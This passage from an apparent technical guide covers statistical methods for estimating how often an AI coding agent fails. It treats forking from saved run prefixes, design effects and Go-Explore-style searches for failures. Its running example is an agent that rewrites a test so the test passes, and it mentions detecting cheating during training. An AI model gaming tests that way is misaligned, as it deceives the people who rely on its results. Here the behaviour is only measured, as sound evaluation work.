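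If the prefixes don't come from the agent's own runs, each one needs a weight equal to how likely the agent is to reach it, divided by how likely the tester's method was to produce it. EleutherAI, a research organisation, tried this to detect cheating early in a model's training. It trained a copy of the model to cheat and used the copy's reasoning as prefixes for the original. Early in training, the weighted estimates were too low by orders of magnitude. Weighting can correct for prefixes that the tester's method produces too often, but not for risky ones it never produces.

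## Correlated continuations and how many forks to take

Taking more forks from one snapshot of the coding agent gives a more precise estimate of that snapshot's rewrite rate, but not of the agent's overall rate. A tester who wants the overall rate has to decide how to divide the budget between new prefixes and more forks from each one.

### Two sources of error

Suppose the tester collects K prefixes from separate runs of one task and starts m forks from each. The tester picks the fork points by a rule that does not depend on how the runs ended. Suppose also, for now, that every run reaches a fork point. The estimate p̂ is the share of all Km forks in which the behaviour appears.

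Luck affects this estimate in two ways. Some prefixes carry a higher risk than others, so the estimate depends on which ones the tester happens to collect. The between-prefix variance measures this:

σ_b² = Var[p(h)].

Each continuation is also partly random. A yes-or-no outcome with probability p has variance p(1 − p), and the average of this over prefixes is the within-prefix variance:

σ_w² = E[p(h)(1 − p(h))].

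Once the prefix is fixed, its forks are independent, so their average differs from p(h) by an error with variance p(h)(1 − p(h))/m. Across prefixes, these averages have variance σ_b² + σ_w²/m. The prefixes are independent of each other, so averaging over K of them divides the variance by K:

Var(p̂) = σ_b²/K + σ_w²/(Km).

Extra forks shrink only the second term, while new prefixes shrink both.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) divides the error of a question-and-answer test in the same way, with questions in place of prefixes and repeated answers in place of forks. In one worked example, where the questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, taking two answers per question instead of one cuts the variance of the score by a third, and taking four cuts it by half. Taking more answers can reduce the variance by at most two thirds.

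### Intraclass correlation and the design effect

The intraclass correlation, r, is the share of the total variation in outcomes that comes from differences between prefixes:

r = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²).

r is also the correlation between the outcomes of two forks from the same prefix. When r = 0, every prefix has the same risk, and when r = 1, all forks from a given prefix have the same outcome. In the earlier table of 100 prefixes, the overall rate is 5% in every row, but r is 0 in the first row, 0.47 in the second and 1 in the third.

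The two variances add up to σ² = μ(1 − μ), the variance of a single full run's outcome when the overall rate is μ. Replacing σ_b² with rσ² and σ_w² with (1 − r)σ² gives

Var(p̂) = (σ²/Km) × [1 + (m − 1)r].

The variance for Km independent full runs would be σ²/Km. The factor in brackets, called the design effect, is how much correlation inflates that variance. Survey statisticians have long faced the same problem, because interviewing several people on one street saves travel but neighbours tend to be alike. Leslie Kish's textbook *Survey Sampling* (1965) gave the design effect its name.

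Dividing the number of forks by the design effect gives the number of independent full runs they are worth:

n_eff = Km / [1 + (m − 1)r].

With a single prefix, the effective sample size is 1/[r + (1 − r)/m], which approaches 1/r from below as m grows. If r is 0.2, one prefix is never worth more than five full runs, however many times the tester forks it.

The effect can be large in ordinary model tests too. Miller's examples include MGSM, a set of 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. Treating all 2,500 questions as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 percentage points, but grouping the versions of each problem gave 1.62. The design effect was therefore about 3.5, which implies an r of about 0.28 between versions of one problem. On a reading test with many questions per passage, the corrected standard error was about three times the naive one. *evalci* (2026) describes a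 software library that makes this correction for repeated samples of the same item.

### Dividing $3,000 between prefixes and forks

Let P be the cost of producing one prefix and C the cost of one continuation. K prefixes with m forks each then cost K(P + mC). Multiplying this cost by the variance cancels K:

cost × variance = σ²(P + mC)[r + (1 − r)/m]

= σ²[rP + (1 − r)C + rmC + (1 − r)P/m].

Only the last two terms depend on m. Their product doesn't change with m, so their sum is smallest when they are equal. The best number of forks is therefore

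m* = √[(P/C)(1 − r)/r].

For the coding agent, P is $90 and C is $10. If r is 0.2, m* is √(9 × 4) = 6. Each prefix with six forks costs $150, so $3,000 pays for 20 prefixes and 120 forks. The design effect is 2, so the 120 forks are equivalent to 60 full runs. The same money would buy only 30 full runs.

The table shows how many independent full runs several $3,000 designs are worth:

| Design | r = 0.05 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
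|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 30 full runs | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 25 prefixes, 3 forks each | 68 | 54 | 38 | 29 |
| 20 prefixes, 6 forks each | 96 | 60 | 34 | 24 |
| 10 prefixes, 21 forks each | 105 | 42 | 19 | 12 |
| 1 prefix, 291 forks | 19 | 5 | 2 | 1 |

The single prefix is the worst choice in every column, and it is also the most misleading. If the overall rate is near 30%, a tester who treats the 291 forks as independent will report a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, but at r = 0.2 the real margin is about 40 points. The tester can't detect this from the forks, because forks from a single prefix don't show how much prefixes differ.

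At r = 0.8, even the design with six forks per prefix is worse than 30 full runs. The formula gives m* = 1 when r reaches P/(P + C), which is 0.9 here. Because forks come in whole numbers, a second fork stops being worthwhile sooner, at r of about 0.82. A moderate error in m matters little, though. Three forks per prefix do fairly well in all four columns, so three is a sensible choice when the tester knows nothing about r.

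The best m changes slowly with cost. If reusing the key-value cache halved C to $5, m* at r = 0.2 would rise only from 6 to about 8. P should also include the cost of runs that never reach the fork point. If 40% of runs reach it and each of the others costs $60, there are 1.5 failed runs for each successful one, so P averages $90 + 1.5 × $60 = $180 and m* is again about 8.

The tester can also move the fork point. Forking at the $50 mark makes each prefix cheaper, but each continuation costs $50, so $3,000 can never buy more than 60 of them. Forking at $90 is worth 60 full runs if r is 0.2 there. The earlier point would be better only if r rose steeply between $50 and $90. For example, if r were 0.05 at $50 and 0.5 at $90, the best design would be worth about 42 full runs at $50 and 38 at $90.

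Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, use the same variance formula for benchmark questions and recommend using as many questions as possible, with few attempts at each. This is right when a new question costs no more than another attempt at an old one. The advice doesn't apply to forks, because a new prefix for the coding agent costs nine times as much as another continuation.

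A tester who wants to know which prefixes are risky needs more forks from each. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) gives the share of the variation in observed averages that reflects real differences, which for m forks per prefix is

mr / [1 + (m − 1)r].

When the correlation between outcomes of forks from the same prefix is r = 0.2, real differences between prefixes account for 60% of the variance in their measured risk with six forks each, and 80% with sixteen. With only six, a prefix can easily look risky by chance.

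### When failures are rare

Suppose 5% of prefixes lead to a serious failure 60% of the time, and the rest never do. The overall failure rate is 3%, and r is about 0.59. The chance that a test with K prefixes and m forks each sees no failure at all is

[0.95 + 0.05 × 0.4^m]^K.

The chance of seeing no failure is about 40% for 30 full runs and 36% for 20 prefixes with six forks each. For one prefix with 291 forks it is 95%, because no fork can fail unless that prefix is risky. The best design in the table is 25 prefixes with three forks each, at 30%. Three forks from a risky prefix already show a failure 94% of the time, so the tester gains more from new prefixes than from further forks.

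A clean result is also easy to overstate. When none of n independent runs fails, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 3/n. Applying this to 291 clean but correlated forks would give a bound of about 1%, a third of the true rate, and the tester would get this misleading result 95% of the time.

If the tester doesn't know r, the safe approach is to count prefixes rather than forks, because each prefix might always lead to the same outcome, making six forks no more informative than one. Twenty clean prefixes then give an upper bound of about 14% on the failure rate, and 30 clean full runs give about 9.5%. So although the 120 forks were slightly more likely to expose the failure, 30 clean full runs give stronger assurance.

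### How r changes during a run

Before the agent has done anything, all runs of a task are in the same state, so r is 0. At the end the outcome is settled, so r is 1. In between, r can't fall as the fork point moves later. A prefix's value is the average value of the longer prefixes that might follow it, and averaging can't increase variance. The between-prefix variance therefore can't shrink as the fork moves later, while the total variance doesn't change. *Branching Policy Optimization* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves an equivalent result for training agents.

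The proof doesn't show how quickly r rises. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents and found that two runs of the same task typically first differed within the first 1% of their tokens. In one pair, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens. One run then searched a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, while the other searched a whole directory and fixed the bug. A fork from the $90 mark would hold all such early choices fixed. But many early differences change only the wording, so their presence doesn't mean that r is already high.

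In the failed runs that Shen and colleagues studied, a median of six steps passed between the largest drop in the agent's chance of success and the point after which it had essentially none. Since that drop usually came early, nearly all forks from the second half of such a run would fail. But they measured these curves only for failed runs, so the results can't give r for all runs.

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured how many choices a model effectively has as it writes. Their branching factor is

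B = exp(H/N),

where N is the number of tokens in the output and H is its entropy, a measure of unpredictability. A model choosing evenly among B tokens at every step would be equally unpredictable. In the Llama models they tested, B usually fell as the output grew longer. When they replaced the start of an output with random tokens, B jumped and then declined again as the model continued. In a small test with a simulated environment, unexpected feedback also raised B compared with news that the plan was working.

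A late fork will therefore often start with fewer plausible next tokens than an early one, unless the agent has just received a surprising tool result. This is consistent with r rising during a run, but the evidence is indirect because B counts wordings, not outcomes. Even at 1.2 choices per token, 1,000 tokens allow about 10^79 equally likely texts, and a single command could determine whether the agent rewrites the test.

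Yang and colleagues also resampled a small reasoning model's answers from the 25th and the 200th token. Accuracy dropped at both points, more sharply at the later one, and they recommend branching early. However, faithful forks can't lower accuracy on average, because the average of p(h) over unselected prefixes equals the overall rate at every fork point. Unless the drop was due to chance, they must have used a selected set of prefixes or sampled the continuations differently from the original runs. Branching early may still make sense for someone who wants varied answers, but this result is weak support for it.

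### Measured values of r

Published values of r for agents usually describe differences between questions. Mustahsan and colleagues ran agents up to 64 times per question and found an r of 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a set of tasks that require reasoning and tool use. On FRAMES, which tests finding and combining information from several documents, r was 0.50 to 0.74. These figures don't show how much the prefixes of a single task differ.

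Two experiments allow rough estimates of r, the correlation between two continuations of one prefix. In the forking system of Wang and colleagues, followers of successful leaders fixed the bug five percentage points more often than followers of failed ones, which puts r at about 0.05. The coding agent's m* would then be 13. But this estimate comes from mid-run forks, mostly on one bug, and the five-point difference has no reported margin of error.

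In the *Divergent Paths* experiment, which resampled only the final diagnosis, most histories led to either ten correct diagnoses or ten incorrect ones. If about half of all the diagnoses were correct, r was at least 0.6 to 0.8, depending on the model. Some of this correlation comes from differences between patients rather than between histories of the same case. Still, the gap between these values and 0.05 suggests that a tester shouldn't reuse a value of r from a different task or fork point.

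The value of more forks also depends on which outcome is being measured. In *Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked at 317 points where a successful coding run first did an unnecessary check, such as rerunning a test that had already passed. At all but one of these points, neither the unnecessary action nor the appropriate alternative changed the repository, so the choice didn't affect whether the task succeeded. When the researchers sampled 12 next actions from each point, at least one was appropriate at 264 of the 317 points. More forks from such a point would reveal almost nothing about task success, but they would still show how often the agent runs unnecessary checks.

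### Estimating r and the error from a pilot

A tester can estimate r from a small pilot with several prefixes and at least two forks from each. If p̂_i is the share of forks from prefix i that show the behaviour, the estimates are

s_w² = average of [m/(m − 1)] p̂_i(1 − p̂_i),

s_b² = (variance of the p̂_i) − s_w²/m,

r̂ = s_b² / (s_b² + s_w²).

The subtraction is necessary because the p̂_i would vary by chance even if all prefixes had the same risk. If s_b² is negative, the tester sets it to zero.

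Suppose a pilot has ten prefixes with four forks each. The agent rewrites the test in none of the forks for three prefixes, one fork for four prefixes, two forks for two prefixes, and all four forks for one prefix. The overall rate is 30%. The variance of the ten shares is 0.094 and s_w² is 0.167. Subtracting s_w²/4 from the variance gives an s_b² of 0.053, so r̂ is 0.24. Without the subtraction, r̂ would be 0.36.

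Mustahsan and colleagues' formula leaves out the subtraction, which probably explains why their estimates fall as they add attempts. For one model on GAIA's hardest questions, the estimate was 0.43 with two attempts per question and 0.30 with 64. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* includes the subtraction. It also warns that selecting runs by their outcomes can bias the estimate, so a tester shouldn't drop prefixes whose forks all ended the same way.

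An estimate of r from ten prefixes is very uncertain. In this example, the usual approximation gives a 95% range from 0 to about 0.6. The tester can still use the estimated r to choose between three and six forks per prefix, and can count the pilot's $1,300 of runs towards the final estimate.

To find the error of the overall rate, the tester averages the forks from each prefix first and treats each average as one observation:

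SE = √[Σ(p̂_i − p̂)² / (K(K − 1))].

In the pilot this gives 9.7 percentage points, whereas treating the 40 forks as independent gives 7.2. If prefixes have different numbers of forks, Miller's formula adds a term to the squared naive error for every pair of outcomes in the same group. With only ten or twenty prefixes, the tester should use a slightly larger multiplier than the usual 1.96 for a 95% interval (2.26 for ten prefixes). If no fork fails, the formula gives an error of zero, so the tester has to use an upper bound instead.

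Another method is the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data with replacement and measures how much the result varies. *PhysDesignBench* (2026), a benchmark of engineering design tasks, resamples tasks first, then the runs within each task. When it kept the tasks fixed and resampled only the runs, the 95% interval for the overall score was just 0.305 to 0.326. A similar interval computed from forks would describe only the prefixes the tester already has. For the overall rate, the tester only needs to resample whole prefixes with all their forks, because the variation among the prefix averages already includes the randomness of the forks.

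### Comparisons are less affected

When a tester forks each prefix into two groups and changes one thing in one group, most of the between-prefix variance cancels. With m forks in each group, the variance of the estimated effect is

τ²/K + (σ_w0² + σ_w1²)/(Km),

where σ_w0² and σ_w1² are the within-prefix variances of the two groups and τ² measures how much the true effect differs between prefixes.

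Suppose the change has a similar effect everywhere, the behaviour's rate is near 30% and r is 0.2. With 20 prefixes and three forks per prefix in each group, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points. With 15 full runs in each group, which use the same total resources, the margin is about 33 points. With one prefix and 145 forks in each group, it is about 11 points, but that result applies only to that prefix, and the tester can't use it to estimate τ².

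He and colleagues use this cancellation to train agents, judging each action against other forks from the same state. Their training updates had 42 to 58% of the variance of those from a standard method that compares full runs. The trained agent succeeded on 67.8% of shopping tasks when forks were placed where the model was least certain of its next action, and on 60.8% when they were placed where it was most certain, which gave nearly identical continuations.

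### Forks of forks

The two-term formula no longer holds if the tester forks a fork. Suppose each of K prefixes leads to L later snapshots, and the tester runs m continuations from each of those. The variance then has three terms:

Var(p̂) = σ_1²/K + σ_2²/(KL) + σ_3²/(KLm).

Here σ_1² comes from differences between the first prefixes, σ_2² from differences between later snapshots with the same first prefix, and σ_3² from the final continuations. For example, 20 prefixes with three later snapshots each and four continuations per snapshot give 240 outcomes. If the three levels account for 20, 30 and 50% of the variance, these outcomes estimate the mean about as precisely as 59 independent full runs. A tester who treated the 60 later snapshots as independent would calculate 96.

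Averaging all continuations that descend from the same original run gives a valid standard error without estimating the variance at each level. The tester needs the separate variances only to decide where to add more forks. Continuations from snapshots at steps 40 and 60 of one run also belong in the same average, because they share the first 40 steps.

Tests that cover several tasks add a level of grouping above the prefixes. Shen and colleagues ran an agent eight times on each of 150 tasks. It succeeded every time on 77 and never on 28, which implies an r of roughly 0.75 between tasks. If a tester pools prefixes from different tasks, these differences will look like differences between prefixes, and r will be far too high. Shen and colleagues also found that 81% of the steps their AI judges blamed came after the largest drop or caused no drop. Treating the judges' 162 answers as independent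 gives a 95% interval of 75 to 87%, but sampling whole tasks widens it to 70 to 92%.

Even separate runs can be correlated if they share a server. Wang and colleagues count each batch of 64 or 128 agents as one observation, because the agents compete for the same queue and cache.

Testers who fork from many successive points can use samples from neighbouring points to help estimate the odds at each one. *Forking Fast* (2026) tests this on models answering multiple-choice questions, using 200 samples at every token as the reference. For a Llama model, a statistical model that smooths across neighbouring points was about 22 times as efficient as raw counts with five samples per token, and 1.6 times as efficient with 100. Spacing the points further apart did little harm over most of the text but made the estimates less accurate around the few tokens where the odds changed sharply.

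## Go-Explore: returning to a state before exploring from it

A tester who only wants to know whether something can happen has to search for a state that leads to it, and reaching that state may take hundreds of correct steps. Go-Explore, an algorithm for this kind of search, saves the states it reaches, returns to a promising one, and then explores from there. Researchers at Uber developed it for video games and simulated robots, and testers later adapted it to look for failures.

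### Rare and misleading rewards

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. It learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action from what it observes, usually a neural network. Learning is hard when almost nothing the program tries earns a reward. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, for example, the player has to cross rooms full of traps and collect keys before much of the game opens up.

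*First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difficulty using the example of a household robot that has to find a coffee machine. If the robot earns a reward only when it arrives, the reward is sparse, and a robot that moves at random may never receive it. Rewarding the robot for getting closer gives it more feedback, but this can be deceptive, because it may lead the robot into a dead end.

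A common remedy is to add a bonus for visiting places the player has rarely been. Ecoffet and colleagues argue that this approach still has two problems, which they call detachment and derailment.

Detachment means losing track of a place that is worth exploring from. Suppose a maze has two wings and the agent earns a bonus for each new room. It explores half of the left wing, then wanders into the right wing and stays there for a long time. Meanwhile, its policy changes and it forgets how to reach the unexplored half of the left wing. The rooms on the way there no longer earn a bonus, so the agent has no incentive to go back.

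Derailment happens when the player's exploration stops it from getting back to a distant state. Suppose a ledge takes 100 correct actions to reach, and any wrong action makes the player fall. If 5% of the player's actions are random mistakes, it reaches the ledge only 0.6% of the time. Cutting the mistakes to 1% raises this to 37%, but then the player tries very little new once it gets there.

### The algorithm step by step

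Go-Explore keeps an archive, a collection of saved states from which it picks its next starting point. At first the archive holds only the start of the game. The algorithm then repeats these steps:

1. Choose a state from the archive.
2. Return to that state without exploring on the way.
3. Explore from it. The original version took 100 random actions in Atari games, with a 95% chance of repeating the previous action each time, so that the player kept moving in one direction for a while.
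4. Assign each state along the way to a cell, a group of similar states that the search treats as one entry in its archive.
5. Update the archive. A state in a new cell goes in, along with the path that led to it. A state in a known cell replaces the stored one if its path is better, which means that it scored higher or was shorter.

The archive prevents detachment because stored states remain available to return to. Returning before exploring also prevents derailment, since the player takes random actions only after it reaches the chosen state.

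### Choosing a state

The basic selection rule gives each cell a weight of

W = 1/√(C + 1),

where C is the number of exploration rounds that have visited the cell. The chance of choosing a cell is its weight divided by the total weight of all cells. With three cells in the archive, the rule might work out like this:

| Cell | Rounds that visited it | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
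| Doorway near the start | 99 | 0.1 | 12.5% |
| Ladder | 24 | 0.2 | 25% |
| Newly found ledge | 3 | 0.5 | 62.5% |

The ledge is five times as likely to be the next starting point as the doorway. Its weight falls as more rounds visit it, which makes other cells more likely starting points. No weight reaches zero, so every cell can still be chosen.

Despite the preference for new cells, Go-Explore may rarely choose a given new cell from a large archive. If there were 1,000 cells like the doorway and only one ledge, the chance of choosing the ledge would be about 0.5%. The count also doesn't reflect what might lie beyond a cell. For one version of Montezuma's Revenge, Ecoffet and colleagues added bonuses for cells with unvisited neighbours and for cells where the player held the most keys.

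*TopoExplore* (Carlson, 2026) adds a bonus based on the shape of the visited area. If the archive surrounds a region that the player hasn't entered, the cells bordering that region get extra weight. Each attempt from a bordering cell reduces that cell's share of the bonus, and after enough failures the algorithm treats the region as sealed. This version found the goal in 167 of 189 test worlds, compared with 152 for ordinary Go-Explore. It didn't raise the score on Montezuma's Revenge, where the archive rarely surrounds an unvisited room.

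### How large a cell should be

In the Atari games, Go-Explore shrinks each screen image to a small greyscale image with only a few shades. Screens that shrink to the same image belong to the same cell. If the cells are too small, nearly every screen counts as new and the archive fills with near-duplicates. If they are too large, a new place can fall into the same cell as an old one, so the algorithm never saves it.

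Go-Explore chooses how much to shrink the pictures by testing different settings on a sample of recent ones. It gives each setting a score of

O = H / √(|n/T − 1| + 1),

where n is the number of cells the setting produces, T is a target number, and H measures how evenly the pictures are spread over the cells, up to a maximum of 1. If the target is 100 cells, a setting that spreads the pictures evenly over 100 cells scores 1, and one that spreads them evenly over 400 scores 0.5. A setting that produces 100 cells but puts most pictures in a few of them also loses points, because H is lower. The algorithm repeats this test at intervals, since the best setting can change as the player reaches new parts of the game.

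Researchers can also define the cells by hand. For Montezuma's Revenge, Ecoffet and colleagues used the player's level, room, approximate position and keys. The keys matter because a player with a key can open doors that a player in the same spot without one can't. If the cells left out keys, the archive would keep only one of these two states, possibly the one without the key.

The same could happen with the coding agent. If a cell recorded only whether the tests pass, a run that fixed the bug and a run that rewrote the test would share one entry, and the search would keep only one of them.

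### Three ways to return

The fastest way to return is to restore a snapshot of the simulator. If the ledge is 1,000 actions from the start and each round explores for 100 actions, a round that starts from a snapshot takes only those 100 actions.

Another way to return to a state is to start again and replay the stored actions. Kim and Hwang (2025), in *Dual-Scale World Models for LLM Agents Towards Hard-Exploration Problems*, do this in text adventure games. Replaying works reliably only if the game responds the same way every time. Researchers often test Atari players on a version in which each action has a 25% chance of being replaced by the previous one. A path with 20 changes of action would then replay exactly only about 0.3% of the time.

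The player can also learn to find its own way back. Ecoffet and colleagues trained a policy to follow the stored path from cell to cell, so that it could recover when something unexpected happened. Training takes time, but the policy can also explore after the player arrives, and it found about four times as many new cells as random actions did.

| Way to return | Actions per round in the example | In a world with randomness |
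|---|---:|---|
| Restore a snapshot | 100 | Returns exactly, but can preserve lucky progress |
| Replay the actions | 1,100 | Often leaves the stored path |
| Follow a trained policy | About 1,100, plus training | Can correct for small differences |

Some environments offer other ways to return to a state. *Go-Browse* (Gandhi and Neubig, 2025) returns a web agent to a page by opening its URL, although this alone won't restore state such as the contents of a shopping basket. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes a program that maps the states it has visited in a game. When it has tried every action it considers worth testing in its current state, it follows the map to the nearest state that still has such actions left to try.

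### Lucky paths and robustification

Restoring snapshots can produce a path that would almost never work in practice. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of a robot that needs to cross a busy highway. It could use a safe overpass some distance away, but the direct route is shorter.

Suppose the highway has ten lanes and the robot has a 10% chance of getting across each one. If it starts from the roadside every time, it will succeed about once in ten billion attempts. If the search saves the robot's state after each lane, it needs about ten attempts per lane, or 100 in total. The direct route is also shorter than the safe route over the bridge, so the archive may replace the bridge route with a crossing that succeeded by luck.

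A path found by restoring snapshots is only a fixed list of actions, so Ecoffet and colleagues added a second phase, robustification, which uses these paths to train a policy that can cope with randomness. Training begins near the end of a successful path. Once the policy scores at least as well as the path did from there, training moves to a slightly earlier point, and this continues back to the start of the game. The game is randomized throughout training, so the policy has to learn to respond when events differ from those on the original path.

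For most of the Atari games, this phase took 10 billion frames (single pictures of the game), compared with 2 billion for the search that supplied the paths. The policy often scored higher than the paths it learned from. On Montezuma's Revenge, the average score rose from 24,758 to 43,791. On Gravitar, it fell from 13,385 to 7,588, so a path found by searching can also score higher than a policy does when the game includes randomness.

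Robustification fails on the direct route across the highway if no policy can follow it reliably. Returning with a trained policy makes the algorithm less likely to favor that route, because the robot has to survive the earlier lanes again on every attempt. Ecoffet and colleagues also suggest recording how often the policy gets back to each cell, and keeping an old route until a shorter one has become reliable. They didn't need this for their games and left it to future work.

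### Results on games and a robot arm

The table shows average scores under the random test conditions. "Picture cells" are the shrunken images, and "hand-defined cells" use features such as the room and position.

| Method | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall |
|---|---:|---:|
| Previous best algorithm | 11,618 | 0 |
| Average human | 4,753 | 6,463 |
| Snapshots, picture cells | 43,791 | 6,954 |
| Snapshots, hand-defined cells | 1,731,645 | 102,571 |
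| Trained return, hand-defined cells | 97,728 | 20,093 |

With hand-defined cells, Go-Explore beat the human record of 1.2 million on Montezuma's Revenge and found all 255 rooms of Pitfall. Its score on Montezuma's Revenge was about 40 times as high as with picture cells, although the hand-defined version also had the extra selection bonuses. The version with trained return never restored a snapshot and still beat the previous best on both games, so returning first helps even when the player has to get back to the state by playing.

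In the simulated robot task, an arm had to pick up an object and put it on a specified shelf. There were four shelves, two of them behind latched doors. The arm received a reward only when the object was on the correct shelf. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, found no rewards in a billion frames. Adding a bonus for rarely visited cells didn't help, even with the same cells that Go-Explore used and after 2 billion frames.

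Go-Explore's search ran for 20 million frames and found successful paths for all four shelves. After robustification, 198 of 200 training runs produced a reliable policy. The bonus method's failure looks like derailment, in that the arm had discovered how to grasp the object but couldn't do so again reliably. In 18 of the 20 runs that Ecoffet and colleagues analysed, visits to cells where the arm grasped the object were at most a tenth as frequent as visits to cells where it only touched the object.

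### Letting a language model choose

Count-based rules and hand-defined cells work for a game with rooms and keys, but they are hard to write for an environment described in ordinary language. *Intelligent Go-Explore* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2024) gives these decisions to a language model, GPT-4 in most of the experiments. The model chooses the most promising state from a numbered list of saved ones. It then chooses each exploratory action, given a list of what it has already tried from that state. Finally, it judges whether each new state is interesting enough to keep. In larger environments, the program instead saves every new state first, then prompts the model to choose which ones to remove.

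Lu and colleagues hoped the model would recognise useful discoveries that nobody had thought to write a rule for. They tested how much each decision mattered by replacing it with a simple rule. The table shows success rates on three tasks: combining four numbers to make 24, placing one object next to another in the BabyAI grid world, and playing a text game about cooking.

| Version | Game of 24 | BabyAI | Cooking game |
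|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full method | 100% | 84% | 92% |
| Random choice of state | 96% | 48% | 76% |
| Keep every new state | 93% | 64% | 64% |
| Random actions | 68% | 24% | 0% |
| Classic Go-Explore with visit counts | 38% | 4% | 0% |

Random actions hurt performance most on every task, so much of the improvement came from having a competent player, which a tester who forks a language-model agent already has. The choice of which states to keep and return to also seems to matter on the two longer tasks, but with only 25 runs per version, some of the smaller differences could be chance.

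The classic version might also have done better with more steps, since it had only 250 in BabyAI, whereas the original Atari searches ran for billions of frames. Its count-based rule also has an advantage over the language model because it keeps giving every cell some chance of being chosen, while the model can discard a state that looks dull but leads somewhere important.

Kim and Hwang built on this method by making several attempts from each chosen state. After each attempt, a language model compares it with earlier ones and writes notes for the next. With 1,000 game actions in total, their method scored higher than Intelligent Go-Explore on seven of ten text games, tied on one and scored lower on two.

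They also tested how many attempts to make from each state. In the game Ludicorp, the average score was 34 with one attempt per state, 74 with three and 53 with five. More attempts gave the model more to compare but left time for fewer states. The minimum number of states was 19 with one attempt each and three with five. The best number of attempts varied between games, and each average came from only three runs. A tester couldn't use these attempts to estimate a success rate from one state, because each attempt had advice from the earlier ones.

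*First Return, Entropy-Eliciting Explore* (2025) applies the same idea to a model's written reasoning. Its training method returns to the points where the model was least certain of its next token and samples new continuations from there.

### Reaching a state and measuring its frequency

Go-Explore is good at reaching new states, but its archive isn't a fair sample of what a player normally does. If 20 of 200 cells contain a failure, the player's failure rate isn't necessarily 10%. Dividing the area around the failure into smaller cells would increase the share of cells that contain a failure without changing the player's behaviour.

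On the highway, multiplying the success rates for the ten lanes gives the true chance of crossing only if the saved states are typical of how the robot reaches each lane. Go-Explore prefers high-scoring or short paths, which may have left the robot in an unusually good position. The exploratory actions may also be random, or come from a model told to look for something new, so the search can reach states that the player would almost never reach in normal use.

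Gandhi and Neubig had web agents explore five websites, keeping the number of proposed tasks at 30 per site and varying how many saved pages the search returned to. The agents visited 183 different pages in total when the search used one starting page per site, 214 with five and 260 with 15. They also completed tasks more often when they started from the relevant page than from the home page, especially when that page was hard to reach. Success rates from saved pages would therefore overstate how often an agent can complete the whole task from the home page.

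## Searching for failures from saved states

A search for failures can use the same loop as Go-Explore's search for rewards. The archive holds partial runs of the system under test, and the search looks for a continuation in which that system fails. For the coding agent, each archive entry would be a snapshot. The search would choose one, restore it, change something the tester controls, such as the next user message, and let the agent continue. If the continuation reached a new kind of state, the search would save that state too.

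A game has a built-in score, but a tester has to write a detector for what counts as a failure. The search keeps whatever triggers the detector, so it tends to find false positives along with the agent's real failures.

### Looking for a car crash

*Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2020) applied the algorithm to a simulated self-driving car. The car approaches a crosswalk at 25 miles per hour while a pedestrian crosses. At each time step, the search sets the pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and velocity, but it doesn't control the car. The search succeeds if the car hits the pedestrian.

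A pedestrian who behaves strangely enough can get hit by almost any car, which says little about the car. Adaptive stress testing therefore looks for the most likely path to a failure. It gives each path a cost of

−Σ log P(a_t | s_t),

where a_t is what the pedestrian and the sensors do at step t, s_t is the state of the simulation, and the sum runs over all steps. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the cheapest path is the most likely one. In practice, Koren and Kochenderfer used a measure of how far each action is from the average action. A path that ends without a collision gets a very large penalty.

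Until the search finds its first collision, these penalties only push it towards ordinary behaviour, which is the wrong direction if a collision requires something unusual. Earlier versions of the method gave extra reward for ending with the pedestrian close to the car, but testers can't always think of such a hint. For example, it is hard to say what it would look like for an agent to be close to rewriting a test.

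Koren and Kochenderfer made three changes to Go-Explore. They defined a cell by the time step and a rounded version of the action, so the search never has to look inside the simulator. To return to a cell, they replayed the actions that had led there. They also combined the usual preference for rarely visited cells with an estimate v of how promising each cell is, updated by

v ← v + [(r + γv*) − v] / N.

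Here r is the cell's own reward, v* is the highest estimate among the cells that directly follow it, γ is 0.99, and N is the number of times the search has reached the cell.

Replay works in this simulation because the search sets all the random errors. It wouldn't work for the coding agent if the tester replayed only the user's messages, because the model would sample new replies. The cells would also be too coarse for an agent, since all runs that start the tests at step 50 would share a cell.

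The experiment compared Go-Explore with two other methods. Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to choose the actions. Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of possible actions and concentrates on branches that have done well or that it has rarely tried. Each method had 100 rounds to find a collision at each of three difficulty levels:

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for getting close to the car | Yes | No | No |
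| Pedestrian's starting distance from the middle of the car's lane | 4 m | 6 m | 6 m |
| Time steps | 50 of 0.1 s | 50 of 0.1 s | 100 of 0.05 s |
| Go-Explore | Collision | Collision | Collision |
| Monte Carlo tree search | Collision | Collision | None found |
| Deep reinforcement learning | Collision | None found | None found |

The medium and hard levels use the same five-second scene, but the hard level divides it into twice as many decisions, which was enough to make tree search fail. Go-Explore was not the best method on the easier levels. On the easy level, where average behaviour already leads to a collision, it found the least likely collisions of the three methods, and on the medium level tree search found likelier collisions than Go-Explore did. Koren and Kochenderfer appear to have run each method once per level, so some of the differences could be luck.

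They then applied a version of Go-Explore's robustification phase to each collision path, training a neural network from the end of the path backwards. The aim was to find a more likely way to reach a collision, and the training produced one in every case. If a search finds a very odd message that makes an agent fail, a tester could similarly look for a more ordinary message that has the same effect.

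Even an exact probability for the most likely path to a collision wouldn't be the car's collision rate, because many other paths may also end in one. That probability would also depend on how well the assumed probabilities describe real pedestrians.

### Go-Explore as a security test

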